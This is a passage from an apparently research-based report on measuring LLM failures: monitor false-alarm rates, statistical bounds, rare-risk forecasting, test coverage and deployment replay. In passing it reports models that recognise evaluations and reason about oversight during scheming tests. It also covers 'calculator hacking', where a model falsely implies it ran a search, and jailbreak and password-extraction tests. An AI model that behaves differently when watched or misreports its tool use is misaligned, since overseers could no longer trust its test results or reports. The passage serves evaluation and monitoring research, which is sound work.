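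XSTest could have provided better evidence because it includes harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports that its guard model, Arbiter, which was not trained on XSTest, wrongly flagged 4.8% of the harmless prompts. Ganguly and colleagues instead used XSTest as one of their attack benchmarks and took the safe examples from their own data, so letting a harmless XSTest prompt through did not improve T3's score. T3's AUROC on XSTest was 0.58 or 0.68, depending on the version, compared with 0.84 for DuoGuard.

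T3 also detected HILL, a jailbreak that disguises harmful requests as a student's questions, with an AUROC of 0.98. This is evidence that T3 detects more than rude language, though the test would be more convincing if it included harmless questions from real students. In another experiment, the safe and harmful examples came from a single dataset and often differed by only a few words. Every method, including T3, did about as well as guessing. The team attributes this to the "safe" examples, many of which contained profanity, and concludes that T3 needs carefully chosen reference data.

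### Predicting wrong answers

*DRIFT* (Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that predicts wrong answers rather than detecting unfamiliar inputs, and it can do so before the model has written anything.

They hypothesize that a model's middle layers contain information about how certain it is, and that the last layers discard this information because it doesn't help to choose the next word. To extract it, they train a *probe*, a small network that reads the activations in one middle layer. The language model first answers thousands of questions that have known answers. GPT-4o marks each answer as right or wrong, and the probe learns to predict the mark. Running the probe takes less than 0.1% of the computation needed to generate one token.

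On four sets of questions, the probe for Qwen2.5-7B had an AUROC of 0.82–0.87 using the question alone, and 0.87–0.94 when it also used the answer. Semantic entropy, an established method that compares several answers to the same question, reached 0.74–0.81. On one of the question sets, probes worked best around layer 20 of 28 and slightly worse near the last layer, which fits the hypothesis.

Bhatnagar and colleagues also trained the probe on one set of questions and tested it on the others. Most of the AUROCs were between 0.72 and 0.88 from the question alone, and between 0.75 and 0.93 with the answer. The probe transferred well, but all four sets contain single questions with definite answers. They did not test longer conversations, tool use, code or summaries. They also say that the probe can't detect mistakes that come from false training data or faulty reasoning, since it measures uncertainty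 and a model may be confidently wrong.

Other studies suggest that probes transfer well when the task stays much the same. In *HACK* (2025), changing the style of prompt reduced a probe's performance by less than 5%. In *No Answer Needed* (2025), Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues found that probes trained on trivia questions also worked on other tests of knowledge, but did poorly on mathematical reasoning. The probes in *Grounding Probes* (2026) scored 0.84–0.94 on question answering in a new dataset, but only 0.68–0.80 on dialogue and 0.64–0.70 on summaries. Their training data included summaries but no dialogue, so training on a type of task did not ensure that they did well on it in a new dataset.

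Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, report the sharpest drop. They trained detectors on individual neurons in five models and six fields, including law, finance and code. The average AUROC fell from 0.783 within a field to 0.563 when they tested a detector on another field. Their method may explain part of the drop, because they had only 1,000 questions per detector to select among hundreds of thousands of neurons. Some of the fields also involved a different task, such as judging whether financial news is positive. The drop is still relevant to general-purpose assistants, because their users often change tasks.

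A probe may also stop working when the developer replaces the model. In a pilot study, *CHORD* (2026) moved trained hallucination detectors between three language models of similar size, and the detectors' accuracy fell almost to chance. DRIFT's probe takes little compute to run, but a developer would probably have to collect new labeled answers for each new model and each substantially different kind of task.

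### When most alarms are false

A detector's usefulness also depends on how rare failures are. Suppose a service has a million conversations, of which 1,000 contain a failure, and its monitor has MOOD's 45% recall and 1% false positive rate. The monitor catches 450 failures and flags 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless conversations, so only about 4% of its 10,440 alarms are real.

In general, if a share $f$ of conversations contain a failure, $R$ is the monitor's recall and $\alpha$ is its false positive rate, then

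$$\text{share of alarms that are real} = \frac{fR}{fR + (1-f)\,\alpha}$$

When failures are this rare, better recall only slightly raises the share of alarms that are real. Even if a monitor caught all 1,000 failures, only 9% of its alarms would be real. Lowering the false positive rate helps more. At a rate of 0.5%, where the MOOD monitors' recall was about 35%, between 6% and 7% of alarms would be real, but the monitor would miss 100 more failures.

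The monitor can still be useful. Checking the 10,440 flagged conversations finds 450 failures, while checking the same number at random would find about 10. But if the service automatically blocked every flagged conversation, it would block 22 harmless ones for each real failure. OpenAI runs a monitor that can stop a conversation, and OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* tells developers that a flag means the agent's actions need review, not that anyone has broken a rule.

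Performance also depends on the type of failure. If all 1,000 failures were hidden tool calls, the monitor with both detectors would catch about 22 of them, and only about one alarm in 450 would be real.

### Why broader use makes it worse

The 1% false positive rate applies only to conversations like those in the reference data. As more kinds of people use a service, more of its harmless conversations will differ from that data, and an OOD detector may flag nearly all of those that do.

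Suppose that 2% of the harmless conversations are as unfamiliar to the monitor as Swahili was to the Mahalanobis-distance detector. The monitor then flags 98.4% of those and 1% of the rest, which raises false alarms from 9,990 to about 29,450. The table keeps the number of failures at 1,000 and recall at 45%. The last column uses the false positive rate the team measured after adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the detector's reference data.

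| Share of harmless conversations that are unfamiliar | Alarms that are real | Alarms that are real, after adding examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.3% | – |
| 2% | 1.5% | 3.8% |
| 10% | 0.4% | 2.6% |

Unfamiliar conversations may also go wrong more often, which would make more of the alarms real. But if 10% of conversations were unfamiliar, the monitor would need to catch about 4,800 failures instead of 450 just to keep the share of real alarms at 4.3%.

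The best response to this problem, shown in the last column, is for developers to check what the detector flags and add the harmless inputs to its reference data. In MOOD, adding the 20 extra conversations cut false alarms on Swahili from 98.4% to 7.6%, while average recall stayed at 44.8%. T3's results on OR-Bench also suggest that a detector can learn a new kind of harmless prompt, although T3 had 3,500 examples. Guard models, which also learn from harmful examples, usually need far more data than that.

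Swahili is a favourable case because one small set of examples covers a whole language. The long tail contains many kinds of unusual request, and some will appear only once, so adding them to the reference data after they set off a false alarm doesn't help. The missing mass therefore limits this method. If 2% of harmless requests are always of types that the detector has not seen and cannot relate to anything it has seen, they will keep causing false alarms however often the developer updates the data.

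Adding harmless examples could also make harmful ones harder to detect. Once the OOD detector treats Swahili as familiar, it is less likely to flag a dangerous conversation in Swahili, and the guard model would have to recognise the danger by itself. MOOD can't test whether it would, because all of its Swahili conversations are harmless. The guard classifies all of them correctly, but this might be because it can tell that they are safe or because it rarely flags anything in Swahili.

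## What a limited test can say about open-ended use

Monitors catch some failures after release, but developers also need to know beforehand how often failures will happen. Any test includes only a tiny part of what people will ask. Developers can still use the results to calculate a statistical upper bound on the failure rate, as long as the test requests are a random sample of the requests the bound is meant to cover.

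### When a test finds no failures

Suppose a model fails on a share $p$ of requests and a developer tests it on $N$ of them, picked independently at random. The model passes every test with probability $(1-p)^N$. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this probability drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^N = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*, and it works well when $N$ is above 30 or so. After 3,000 tests without a failure, a developer can be 95% confident that the model fails on fewer than about 0.1% of such requests. The true rate might be zero or 0.09%, and the test can't distinguish between the two. A single failure in the 3,000 would raise the bound to about 0.16%.

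The *Clopper–Pearson interval* is a standard exact method that also handles tests with some failures. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, apply it to a single prompt that a model answers many times. With no failures in $n$ answers, the upper limit on the failure rate is $1-(\alpha/2)^{1/n}$. For 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and the limit is about 3.7/$n$, slightly higher than the rule of three gives, because the interval splits the 5% chance of error between an upper and a lower limit. The limit applies only to the prompt tested, so even three thousand answers without a failure are very little evidence about any other prompt.

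How much a clean result shows also depends on how reliably failures are detected. Medical researchers apply the rule of three to side effects that never appeared in a trial, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were. If a grader detects only half of a model's failures, 3,000 tests with no detected failures give an upper bound of 0.2% on the failure rate. At 39%, the average recall of MOOD's Gemma monitor with both detectors on the held-out failures, the bound is about 0.25%.

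### A separate bound for each task type

A thousand tests without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the overall failure rate is at most 0.3%. If the developer spreads them over 500 task types, though, each type gets two tests, and two passes show only that the type's failure rate is at most $1-\sqrt{0.05}$, or 78%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that in drug trials the rule of three also works for subgroups, such as patients of a certain age or gender. But each subgroup's bound can use only tests from that subgroup.

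| Clean tests per task type | 95% bound for that type | Total tests for 500 types |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 1,000 |
| 10 | 26% | 5,000 |
| 59 | 5% | 29,500 |
| 299 | 1% | 149,500 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 1,497,500 |

Even these totals are optimistic, because each bound has a 5% chance of being wrong. To be 95% confident that all 500 bounds hold, a developer could require 99.99% confidence in each one. Two tests without a failure would then give an upper bound of 99% on the failure rate.

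Suppose the model fails 10% of the time on one of the 500 types and never on the others. Two tests of that type would miss the problem 81% of the time. If the type makes up one request in 500, the overall failure rate is 0.02%, well below the 0.3% bound. But for someone who uses the model only for that type of task, it would still fail 10% of the time.

The developer also has to choose how to divide the tests among types of request. If every type gets the same number, the 0.3% bound applies to an average that weights rare and common types equally, not to the failure rate in use. If the tests follow each type's share of use, the bound does apply to real use, but a type that makes up one request in 10,000 will probably get no tests. Neither method directly measures failures on the missing mass, the share of use made up of types that aren't in the test.

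Developers can get tighter bounds by assuming that task types resemble each other, so that if 499 of 500 types pass every test, the last one probably works too. This assumption is reasonable when the types rely on the same skills, and models can often recombine familiar skills. It is risky when a type differs from the rest in a way that affects safety. For example, one model refused far fewer harmful requests on agent tasks in Kiswahili than in English.

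### Rare failures in a narrow system

Rare failures are hard to rule out even in a system with only one job. *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, calculates how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show they are as safe as human drivers. Crashes in the US killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, the cars would need about 3 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or 275 million miles, without a death.

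| Goal, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show, with no failures, that the rate is at most the human rate | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate a rate equal to the human one to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show that the rate is 20% below the human rate | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

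The last row assumes an 80% chance that the test detects a real improvement of that size. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Road tests can measure how often cars crash, but deaths are too rare to measure before release. As cars get safer, confirming their lower failure rates takes even more miles.

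Developers of language models can collect evidence much faster. After OpenAI released GPT-5.4, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues searched about 700,000 samples of ChatGPT traffic for new kinds of misbehaviour (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, 2026). They assumed that there were at most ten new kinds and that their search would find any kind that appeared at least ten times. Under those assumptions, they could be 95% confident of finding every new kind that occurred in at least 0.003% of cases, and they found none.

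The rule of three would give a bound about seven times lower, but only if the search could detect a new misbehaviour from a single example. Requiring ten appearances is more realistic, though there is little evidence that the search is even that sensitive. The team's main evidence is that the search would have found one fairly common behaviour from an earlier model.

Assistants are also harder to test than cars because their tasks vary more. A recipe and a legal translation have very little in common, unlike one mile of driving and the next, so even a large set of tests can have only a few tests for each of many task types.

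### When rare failures become likely

A failure rate that is too low to measure in a test can still produce regular failures in a busy service. If each use has a one-in-a-million chance of failure, a million uses produce one expected failure. The chance of at least one is

$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 63\%$$

If a system fails on average once in a million uses, the chance of at least one failure in a million uses is about 63%. It is below 100% because some sets of a million uses would contain several failures and others none. After three million uses, the chance reaches 95%. By the same arithmetic, known as the rule of three, a developer would need three million tests without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most one in a million.

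A service that receives a million requests a day could therefore pass 3,000 tests without a failure and still fail as many as 1,000 times a day. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that people query language models billions of times a day. At one failure per million queries, each billion queries would produce about 1,000 failures.

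The expected number of failures grows in proportion to use, but it also depends on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) collected 9,000 answers from each of several models to the same 90 prompts. GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, produced gibberish in 6.10% of its answers, while Google's Gemma produced almost none. But Gemma failed to refuse in 14.14% of its answers, substantially more often than GPT-OSS. The gap between the models' failure rates therefore depended on the definition of failure, and over a large number of queries it would amount to many thousands of expected incidents.

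### Forecasting from near misses

A developer can learn more from a clean test by measuring how close each query came to causing a failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these near misses to forecast the riskiest query in a much larger deployment. Their method has four steps:

1. For each test query, estimate the probability $p$ that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They call this the query's *elicitation probability*.
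2. Convert each probability to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$. Riskier queries have higher scores.
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate the share $S$ of all queries that would score higher than each one. For the highest score among 1,000 queries, this is about one in 1,000. Then fit a straight line, $\log S = a\psi + b$.
4. Extend the line to find the score that only one query in $n$ would exceed, $\psi_n = -(\log n + b)/a$, and convert it back to a probability, $p = e^{-e^{-\psi_n}}$.

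Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries, and the fitted line passes through a score of −2.6 at one query in 100 and −1.9 at one in 1,000. Every tenfold increase in queries then adds 0.7 to the highest expected score.

| One query in | Score | Probability of the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.6 | 0.00014% |
| 1,000 | −1.9 | 0.12% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −1.2 | 3.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −0.5 | 19% |

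The riskiest query in the test would cause the behaviour about once in 800 answers, so a test with one answer per query would almost certainly not show it. The riskiest of 100,000 queries would cause it about once in five answers, according to the forecast.

The method works only if the line stays straight beyond the test data. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, shows that under fairly general conditions these values follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume one of them, the Gumbel pattern, for which the line is approximately straight. This assumption is plausible, but ten points from one test can't establish that it holds at a hundred times the scale.

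Most of the team's tests used queries that sought information about dangerous substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They compared their method with a *log-normal* baseline, which fits a bell curve to the logarithms of all the scores and so relies mainly on ordinary queries. The new method's average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4, or a factor of about 250, for the baseline. The new method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline.

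Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they may lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The method makes fewer of them partly because it tends to overestimate. Its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If that figure and the average error cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been off by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. The method seems useful for checking whether a problem is likely to appear at scale, but a single forecast is unreliable.

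The team also forecast the chance that at least one of $n$ answers would show the behaviour:

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

This chance can be high even when each query is very safe on its own, as in the one-in-a-million example. With 1,000 test queries, the average error was 1.3 powers of ten, compared with 2.5 for the baseline.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on toxic prompts from WildChat and got worse results. They forecast the highest probability, on any prompt, that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one case, which they picked to illustrate a large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest probability among another 2,050. That forecast was too low by a factor of about 60, although both sets were random samples of the same prompts and the second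 was only about eight times larger.

A forecast of risk can be too low when deployment includes a rare kind of query that the test missed. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, 0.32% of the prompts were much stronger attacks than the rest. A test of 44 prompts had about an 87% chance of containing none of them, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. When the test contained none, the forecast was based only on the weaker attacks. A long tail of requests creates the same problem, since any rare type might be much riskier than the common ones.

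Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its highest risks become easier to forecast. This training cut the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60 in the password game and a factor of about 3 on the toxic prompts. The largest model they trained this way had 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the approach works for leading assistants.

### Importance sampling

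Jones and colleagues mostly calculated the probability of one specific answer, because it takes many samples to estimate how often a model gives *any* harmful answer. Angell and colleagues reduce that cost with *importance sampling*. They sample answers from a second model that is more prone to the behaviour, then reweight each answer by how likely the original model was to give it:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} h(x_i)\,\frac{p_{\text{original}}(x_i)}{p_{\text{second}}(x_i)}$$

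Here $k$ is the number of answers, and $h(x_i)$ is 1 if a judge model classifies answer $x_i$ as harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose the original model gives a particular harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the second model gives it half the time. Each time the answer appears, it counts as 0.0001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.0002 of a failure. In 500 samples from the second model, it appears about 250 times, for a total of 0.05. Dividing by 500 gives the correct rate of one in 10,000. If the 500 samples came from the original model instead, they would have a 95% chance of containing no failures.

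On several open models, importance sampling matched estimates from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It works less well when the second model rarely gives the harmful answers that the original model does. Those answers count very heavily in the estimate, so the result depends on whether any happen to appear in the sample. Nazeri and colleagues object that neither this method nor the forecasts of Jones and colleagues come with a guarantee of accuracy. Importance sampling also needs access to the model's weights. Schwarzer and Niekum warn that deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous even in a test.

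A test that samples one answer per query can miss most of the queries that a model sometimes answers harmfully. Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B. The model gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them when sampled once per request, and at least one harmful answer to 74.0% when sampled 10,000 times per request.

They then had another model reword each request in 25 ways, without trying to make it more effective. The rewording often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Llama 3.1 8B, the probability rose from about one in eight million to 28% with the riskiest rewording. A developer who treats all 26 versions as one task type and tests only the original would badly misjudge the risk.

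The team also used some of the reworded requests to forecast the highest risk among the others, and the forecasts were reliable. But they split the 7,725 rewordings at random, 30% for the test and 70% for the simulated deployment, so almost every original request would have had versions in both sets. This is good evidence that the method can forecast the risk from new wordings of familiar requests, but not that it can do so for new requests.

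### Which requests the result applies to

All these methods assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. A benchmark may not satisfy this assumption, because its designers usually choose the questions for a purpose.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two meanings of a test score. *Benchmark accuracy* is how well a model does on the benchmark's own questions, and *generalized accuracy* is how well it would do on all the similar questions the benchmark might have included.

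Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions, and a model always gets 80 of them right and always gets the other 20 wrong. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 80%. Its generalized accuracy is less certain, because another 100 questions might have been easier or harder, and the 95% interval runs from about 72% to 88%. With $K$ questions and $m$ tries at each, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{K} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}{Km}$$

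where the first term comes from differences between questions and the second from inconsistent answers to the same question. More tries reduce only the second term. For benchmark accuracy, the first term disappears.

The distinction can change which model appears better. NIST's *New Report* describes results for 22 models on three benchmarks and notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. It also describes statistical models that pool information across questions, which give narrower intervals but require more assumptions.

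Even generalized accuracy covers only questions like those in the benchmark. A precise score on graduate-level science questions is weak evidence of how well the model translates Faroese tax letters. To apply a test result to real use, a developer needs some reason to think that the test resembles that use, and the size of the test doesn't provide one.

A simple bound shows why. Suppose 3,000 clean tests represent a service's existing traffic, and new users then bring requests unlike any in the test. If these make up a share $s$ of all requests, the test alone guarantees only that

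$$F \;\leq\; (1-s)\,\frac{3}{N} + s$$

because the model might fail on every new request. If 2% of requests are new, the bound rises from 0.1% to 2.1%. Three million clean tests of the old traffic would lower it only to 2.0%.

This is a worst case, and a broadly trained model will probably handle many of the new requests. If it fails on 20% of them, the overall rate is at most about 0.5%. But the 20% figure has to come from other evidence, such as a test of similar requests.

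There is some evidence that successive versions of one product receive similar enough traffic for conversations with one version to help predict how the next will behave. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write the next reply in conversations that users had with an earlier model, then used the results to predict how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave after release. The change in traffic alone would have put even the worst prediction off by a factor of only about 2.5. Larger errors came mostly from differences between the test software and the real service. Across three models, the average error was a factor of 1.75 with recent ChatGPT conversations and 2.44 with WildChat conversations from 2023–24, so older data from a different group of users gave less accurate but still useful predictions.

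These results cover misbehaviour common enough to measure in ordinary ChatGPT conversations without file attachments. Rarer failures are a harder test of the assumption. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. The chance of seeing it would be about 10%, even if the traffic did not change.

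Forecasts of the highest risks are also more sensitive to changes in traffic than averages are. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that, in a large enough deployment, two distributions that are almost identical by common measures can differ by any amount in their highest scores. In the password game, the squared error of the forecast rose from 3.08 to 13.83 when they drew the test prompts only from the mildest kind of attack and the deployment prompts from the other kinds.

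Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test queries from past use or a small trial release. They did not test changes in the kind of query, but they acknowledge that people may use a new model in new ways and that attackers may adapt to it. Suppose one query in a million makes a model fail. If someone posts such a query online and 10,000 people copy it into a service that receives a million requests that day, the failure rate rises to about 1%, although the model hasn't changed. A test on earlier traffic could not have predicted that rise, because people sent the query only after they learned that it made the model fail.

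## Building tests that represent real use

A statistical bound applies only to requests like those in the test, so developers need test requests that resemble what people will ask. They have to decide which differences between requests matter, then find requests that vary in those ways.

### Measuring coverage

*Test coverage* is the share of real use that a test set represents. To calculate it by task type, a developer decides how many tests $m$ a type needs before it counts as covered, then adds up the shares of the covered types:

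$$C = \sum_{k:\, n_k \geq m} p_k$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of tests of type $k$ and $p_k$ is that type's share of requests. In the earlier example of a million task types that follow Zipf's law, tests of the thousand most common types would cover 52% of requests but only 0.1% of types.

Coverage can be calculated the same way for languages, input formats, conversation lengths and tools. However, high coverage of each condition doesn't guarantee high coverage of all of them together. If a test set covers 90% of use on each of eight conditions, and the conditions are independent, only 0.9⁸, or about 43%, of requests are covered on all eight. The figure could be as low as 20% if no request is uncovered on more than one condition.

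Even that calculation overstates coverage, because it counts a photograph of a Kiswahili letter as covered if the tests include Kiswahili text and photographs of English documents. A stricter measure counts pairs of values, such as "Kiswahili" and "photograph", that appear together in a test.

### Covering every pair

In *pairwise testing*, every pair of values appears together in at least one test. Suppose a developer wants to vary four conditions with three values each. Testing every combination would take 3⁴ = 81 tests, but nine are enough to cover every pair:

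| Test | Language | Input | Length | Tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | English | Typed text | 1 message | None |
| 2 | English | Photograph | 10 messages | Web search |
| 3 | English | Spreadsheet | 100 messages | Email |
| 4 | Japanese | Typed text | 10 messages | Email |
| 5 | Japanese | Photograph | 100 messages | None |
| 6 | Japanese | Spreadsheet | 1 message | Web search |
| 7 | Kiswahili | Typed text | 100 messages | Web search |
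| 8 | Kiswahili | Photograph | 1 message | Email |
| 9 | Kiswahili | Spreadsheet | 10 messages | None |

There are six ways to choose two of the four conditions, and each choice gives nine pairs of values, for a total of 54. Each test covers six pairs and no pair appears twice, so nine tests cover them all. Fewer tests wouldn't be enough, because language and input format alone have nine combinations.

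Covering every pair of values instead of every combination saves far more tests when there are more conditions. Eight conditions with twenty values each have 25.6 billion combinations but only 11,200 pairs, and 529 tests can cover all the pairs. The developer takes a prime number slightly above 20, such as 23, and writes one test for every choice of two numbers $a$ and $b$ from 0 to 22. In each test, condition $j$ gets the remainder of $a + jb$ after division by 23. Because 23 is prime, every pair of values for any two conditions appears in exactly one test. The developer then replaces the three surplus values with real ones.

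Pairwise testing can miss failures that need three conditions at once. The nine tests above include only 36 of the 108 three-way combinations. None of them combines Kiswahili, 100 messages and email, so an assistant could pass all nine and still send emails without permission late in a long Kiswahili conversation. The 529 tests include fewer than 7% of the three-way combinations.

A single test per pair is also weak evidence about a language model, whose answers vary. Pairwise tests are better for finding problems than for measuring how common they are in use, because a third of the nine tests are in Kiswahili no matter how few users write in it. The tests can't include a value that nobody listed, such as voice messages.

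### Fixed benchmarks

A fixed benchmark makes models easy to compare because they all get the same questions, but those questions stay the same while people's requests change. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives other reasons why a benchmark score can differ from performance at work. Designers often set the difficulty to show progress over older models rather than to compare models with people. They also tend to choose tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for particular benchmarks.

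Combining many benchmarks into one score can hide large differences. The research group Epoch AI combines benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On software engineering alone, however, Fable led by 167 to 164 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*).

Researchers call the difference between test results and real-world performance the *evaluation gap*. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. They also describe models' abilities as "jagged" because leading systems can answer expert-level science questions but struggle to recover from basic errors in longer pieces of work. A benchmark of separate questions would not reveal this weakness.

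Williams and colleagues measured how easily a model can recognise a test by asking GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behaviour as real use or evaluation. It labelled 98.9–100% of records from traditional evaluations as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations. Most of the clues were in the format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py".

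A model that can recognise a test when asked may still behave the same way during one. But in tests for scheming and cheating, GPT-5.2 reasoned about the oversight process in 62–76% of cases, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. Good behaviour in those tests is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour in real use.

### Tasks from real work

Tasks from people's jobs can test longer and messier work. In *APEX-Agents* (2026), agents use realistic files and software to complete tasks created by investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers. These professions make up only a small part of what people do with a general-purpose model. OpenAI's GDPval, which hundreds of experts helped build, covers a wide range of jobs. GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on it, yet Epoch AI pointed out that AI's economic effects remained muted. This suggests that even a realistic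 benchmark can leave out important parts of a job, although companies may also have been slow to adopt the models.

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each task had a rubric listing requirements based on the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

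Hong and colleagues stress that 65% still counts as failing the task, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if a person had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then treated these failures as a key finding about the models. A test that checked only whether the experiment ran might have missed this mistake.

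In November, Hong (2026) reported results with newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of the six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index. Based on the index alone, Epoch would have had no reason to prefer either model for its own work.

The 17-point gap comes from one small research organisation and might not hold elsewhere. If the test had as few tasks as it did in October, 62-point leads on three of them would be enough to produce the gap. Epoch also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually does it acceptably in one try. Dropping tasks that models can already do keeps the test difficult, but the average score then understates how much of the whole job a model can do.

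Hand grading limits how many such tasks an organisation can run. Models may be poor replacements for human graders, since in November they scored their own output above better human work.

### Replaying past conversations

Expert tasks can show how well a model does a job, but not how often people ask for it. To test a realistic mix of requests, a developer can replay an older model's conversations with a new one. OpenAI piloted this method before it released GPT-5.4, and Williams and colleagues used it to predict that model's misbehaviour. They picked user messages at random from recent conversations, deleted everything after each one, and had the new model write the next reply. AI graders then counted known kinds of misbehaviour in the replies, and an automated search looked for new kinds. After release, the researchers ran the same graders on real traffic to measure how accurate the predictions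 were.

*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compares replay with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", which had made earlier models misbehave. For kinds of disallowed content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after release, replay predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the challenging prompts. The new model, GPT-5.2, also had trouble telling replayed conversations from real ones, and labelled 5.1% of the replayed conversations as evaluations, about the same share as for real ones.

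Replay did less well when compared with simply assuming that rates would not change. Its predictions were better for only 11 of GPT-5.4's 20 kinds of misbehaviour and no better on average, partly because many rates hardly changed between versions. Where rates did change by a factor of at least 1.5, replay was closer for eight of the 11 kinds.

Its worst miss was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had run a search. The team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. They mainly blame the replay software, as they do for most of their large errors. The problem may therefore be fixable, but the prediction would have badly misled a developer who relied on it.

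Replaying an agent's work is harder still, because the agent needs files and websites that may have changed, and an untested model could damage live systems. The team therefore had another AI model simulate the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A judge model was shown a real and a simulated version of the same session and asked to pick the real one. At first, it picked the simulated version only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to chance, when the simulator could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services. The judge and the simulator both used GPT-5.4, so a different judge might detect differences that this one missed.

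Privacy limits which conversations a developer can replay. OpenAI removed identifying information and used ChatGPT conversations only from people who let it use their data to improve its models. It also left out temporary chats and all traffic from ChatGPT Enterprise, the API and its coding agent Codex. People may well use temporary chats for their most sensitive questions. A law firm on an Enterprise plan also can't assume that the results apply to its work.

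Outside evaluators usually have no access to private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether public conversations from WildChat could be used instead. Predictions based on WildChat were useful for ordinary chat, but errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of failure most closely linked to agents, such as lying about tools. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

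Past conversations also can't include uses that a new feature makes possible. If a new version can operate a user's phone and the old one couldn't, the logs won't show what might go wrong when it does. Williams and colleagues compared successive GPT-5 models, and they caution that their results are not evidence that replay would work after a sudden change in what a model can do. More recent logs would, however, help with gradual changes in use.

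### Simulated users

A developer can also have an AI model play the user. This can produce long conversations, messages in rare languages and requests for features that nobody has used, without exposing anyone's private messages. Anthropic's Petri, for example, generates multi-turn conversations to look for serious problems such as deception and attempts to escape oversight.

Simulated users may not behave like real ones. In Suh and Chang's experiment, the simulated user's training data greatly affected how many maths problems the assistant solved. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, tested newer models only on conversations with a single user message, because they could not assume that simulated user replies would have any validity.

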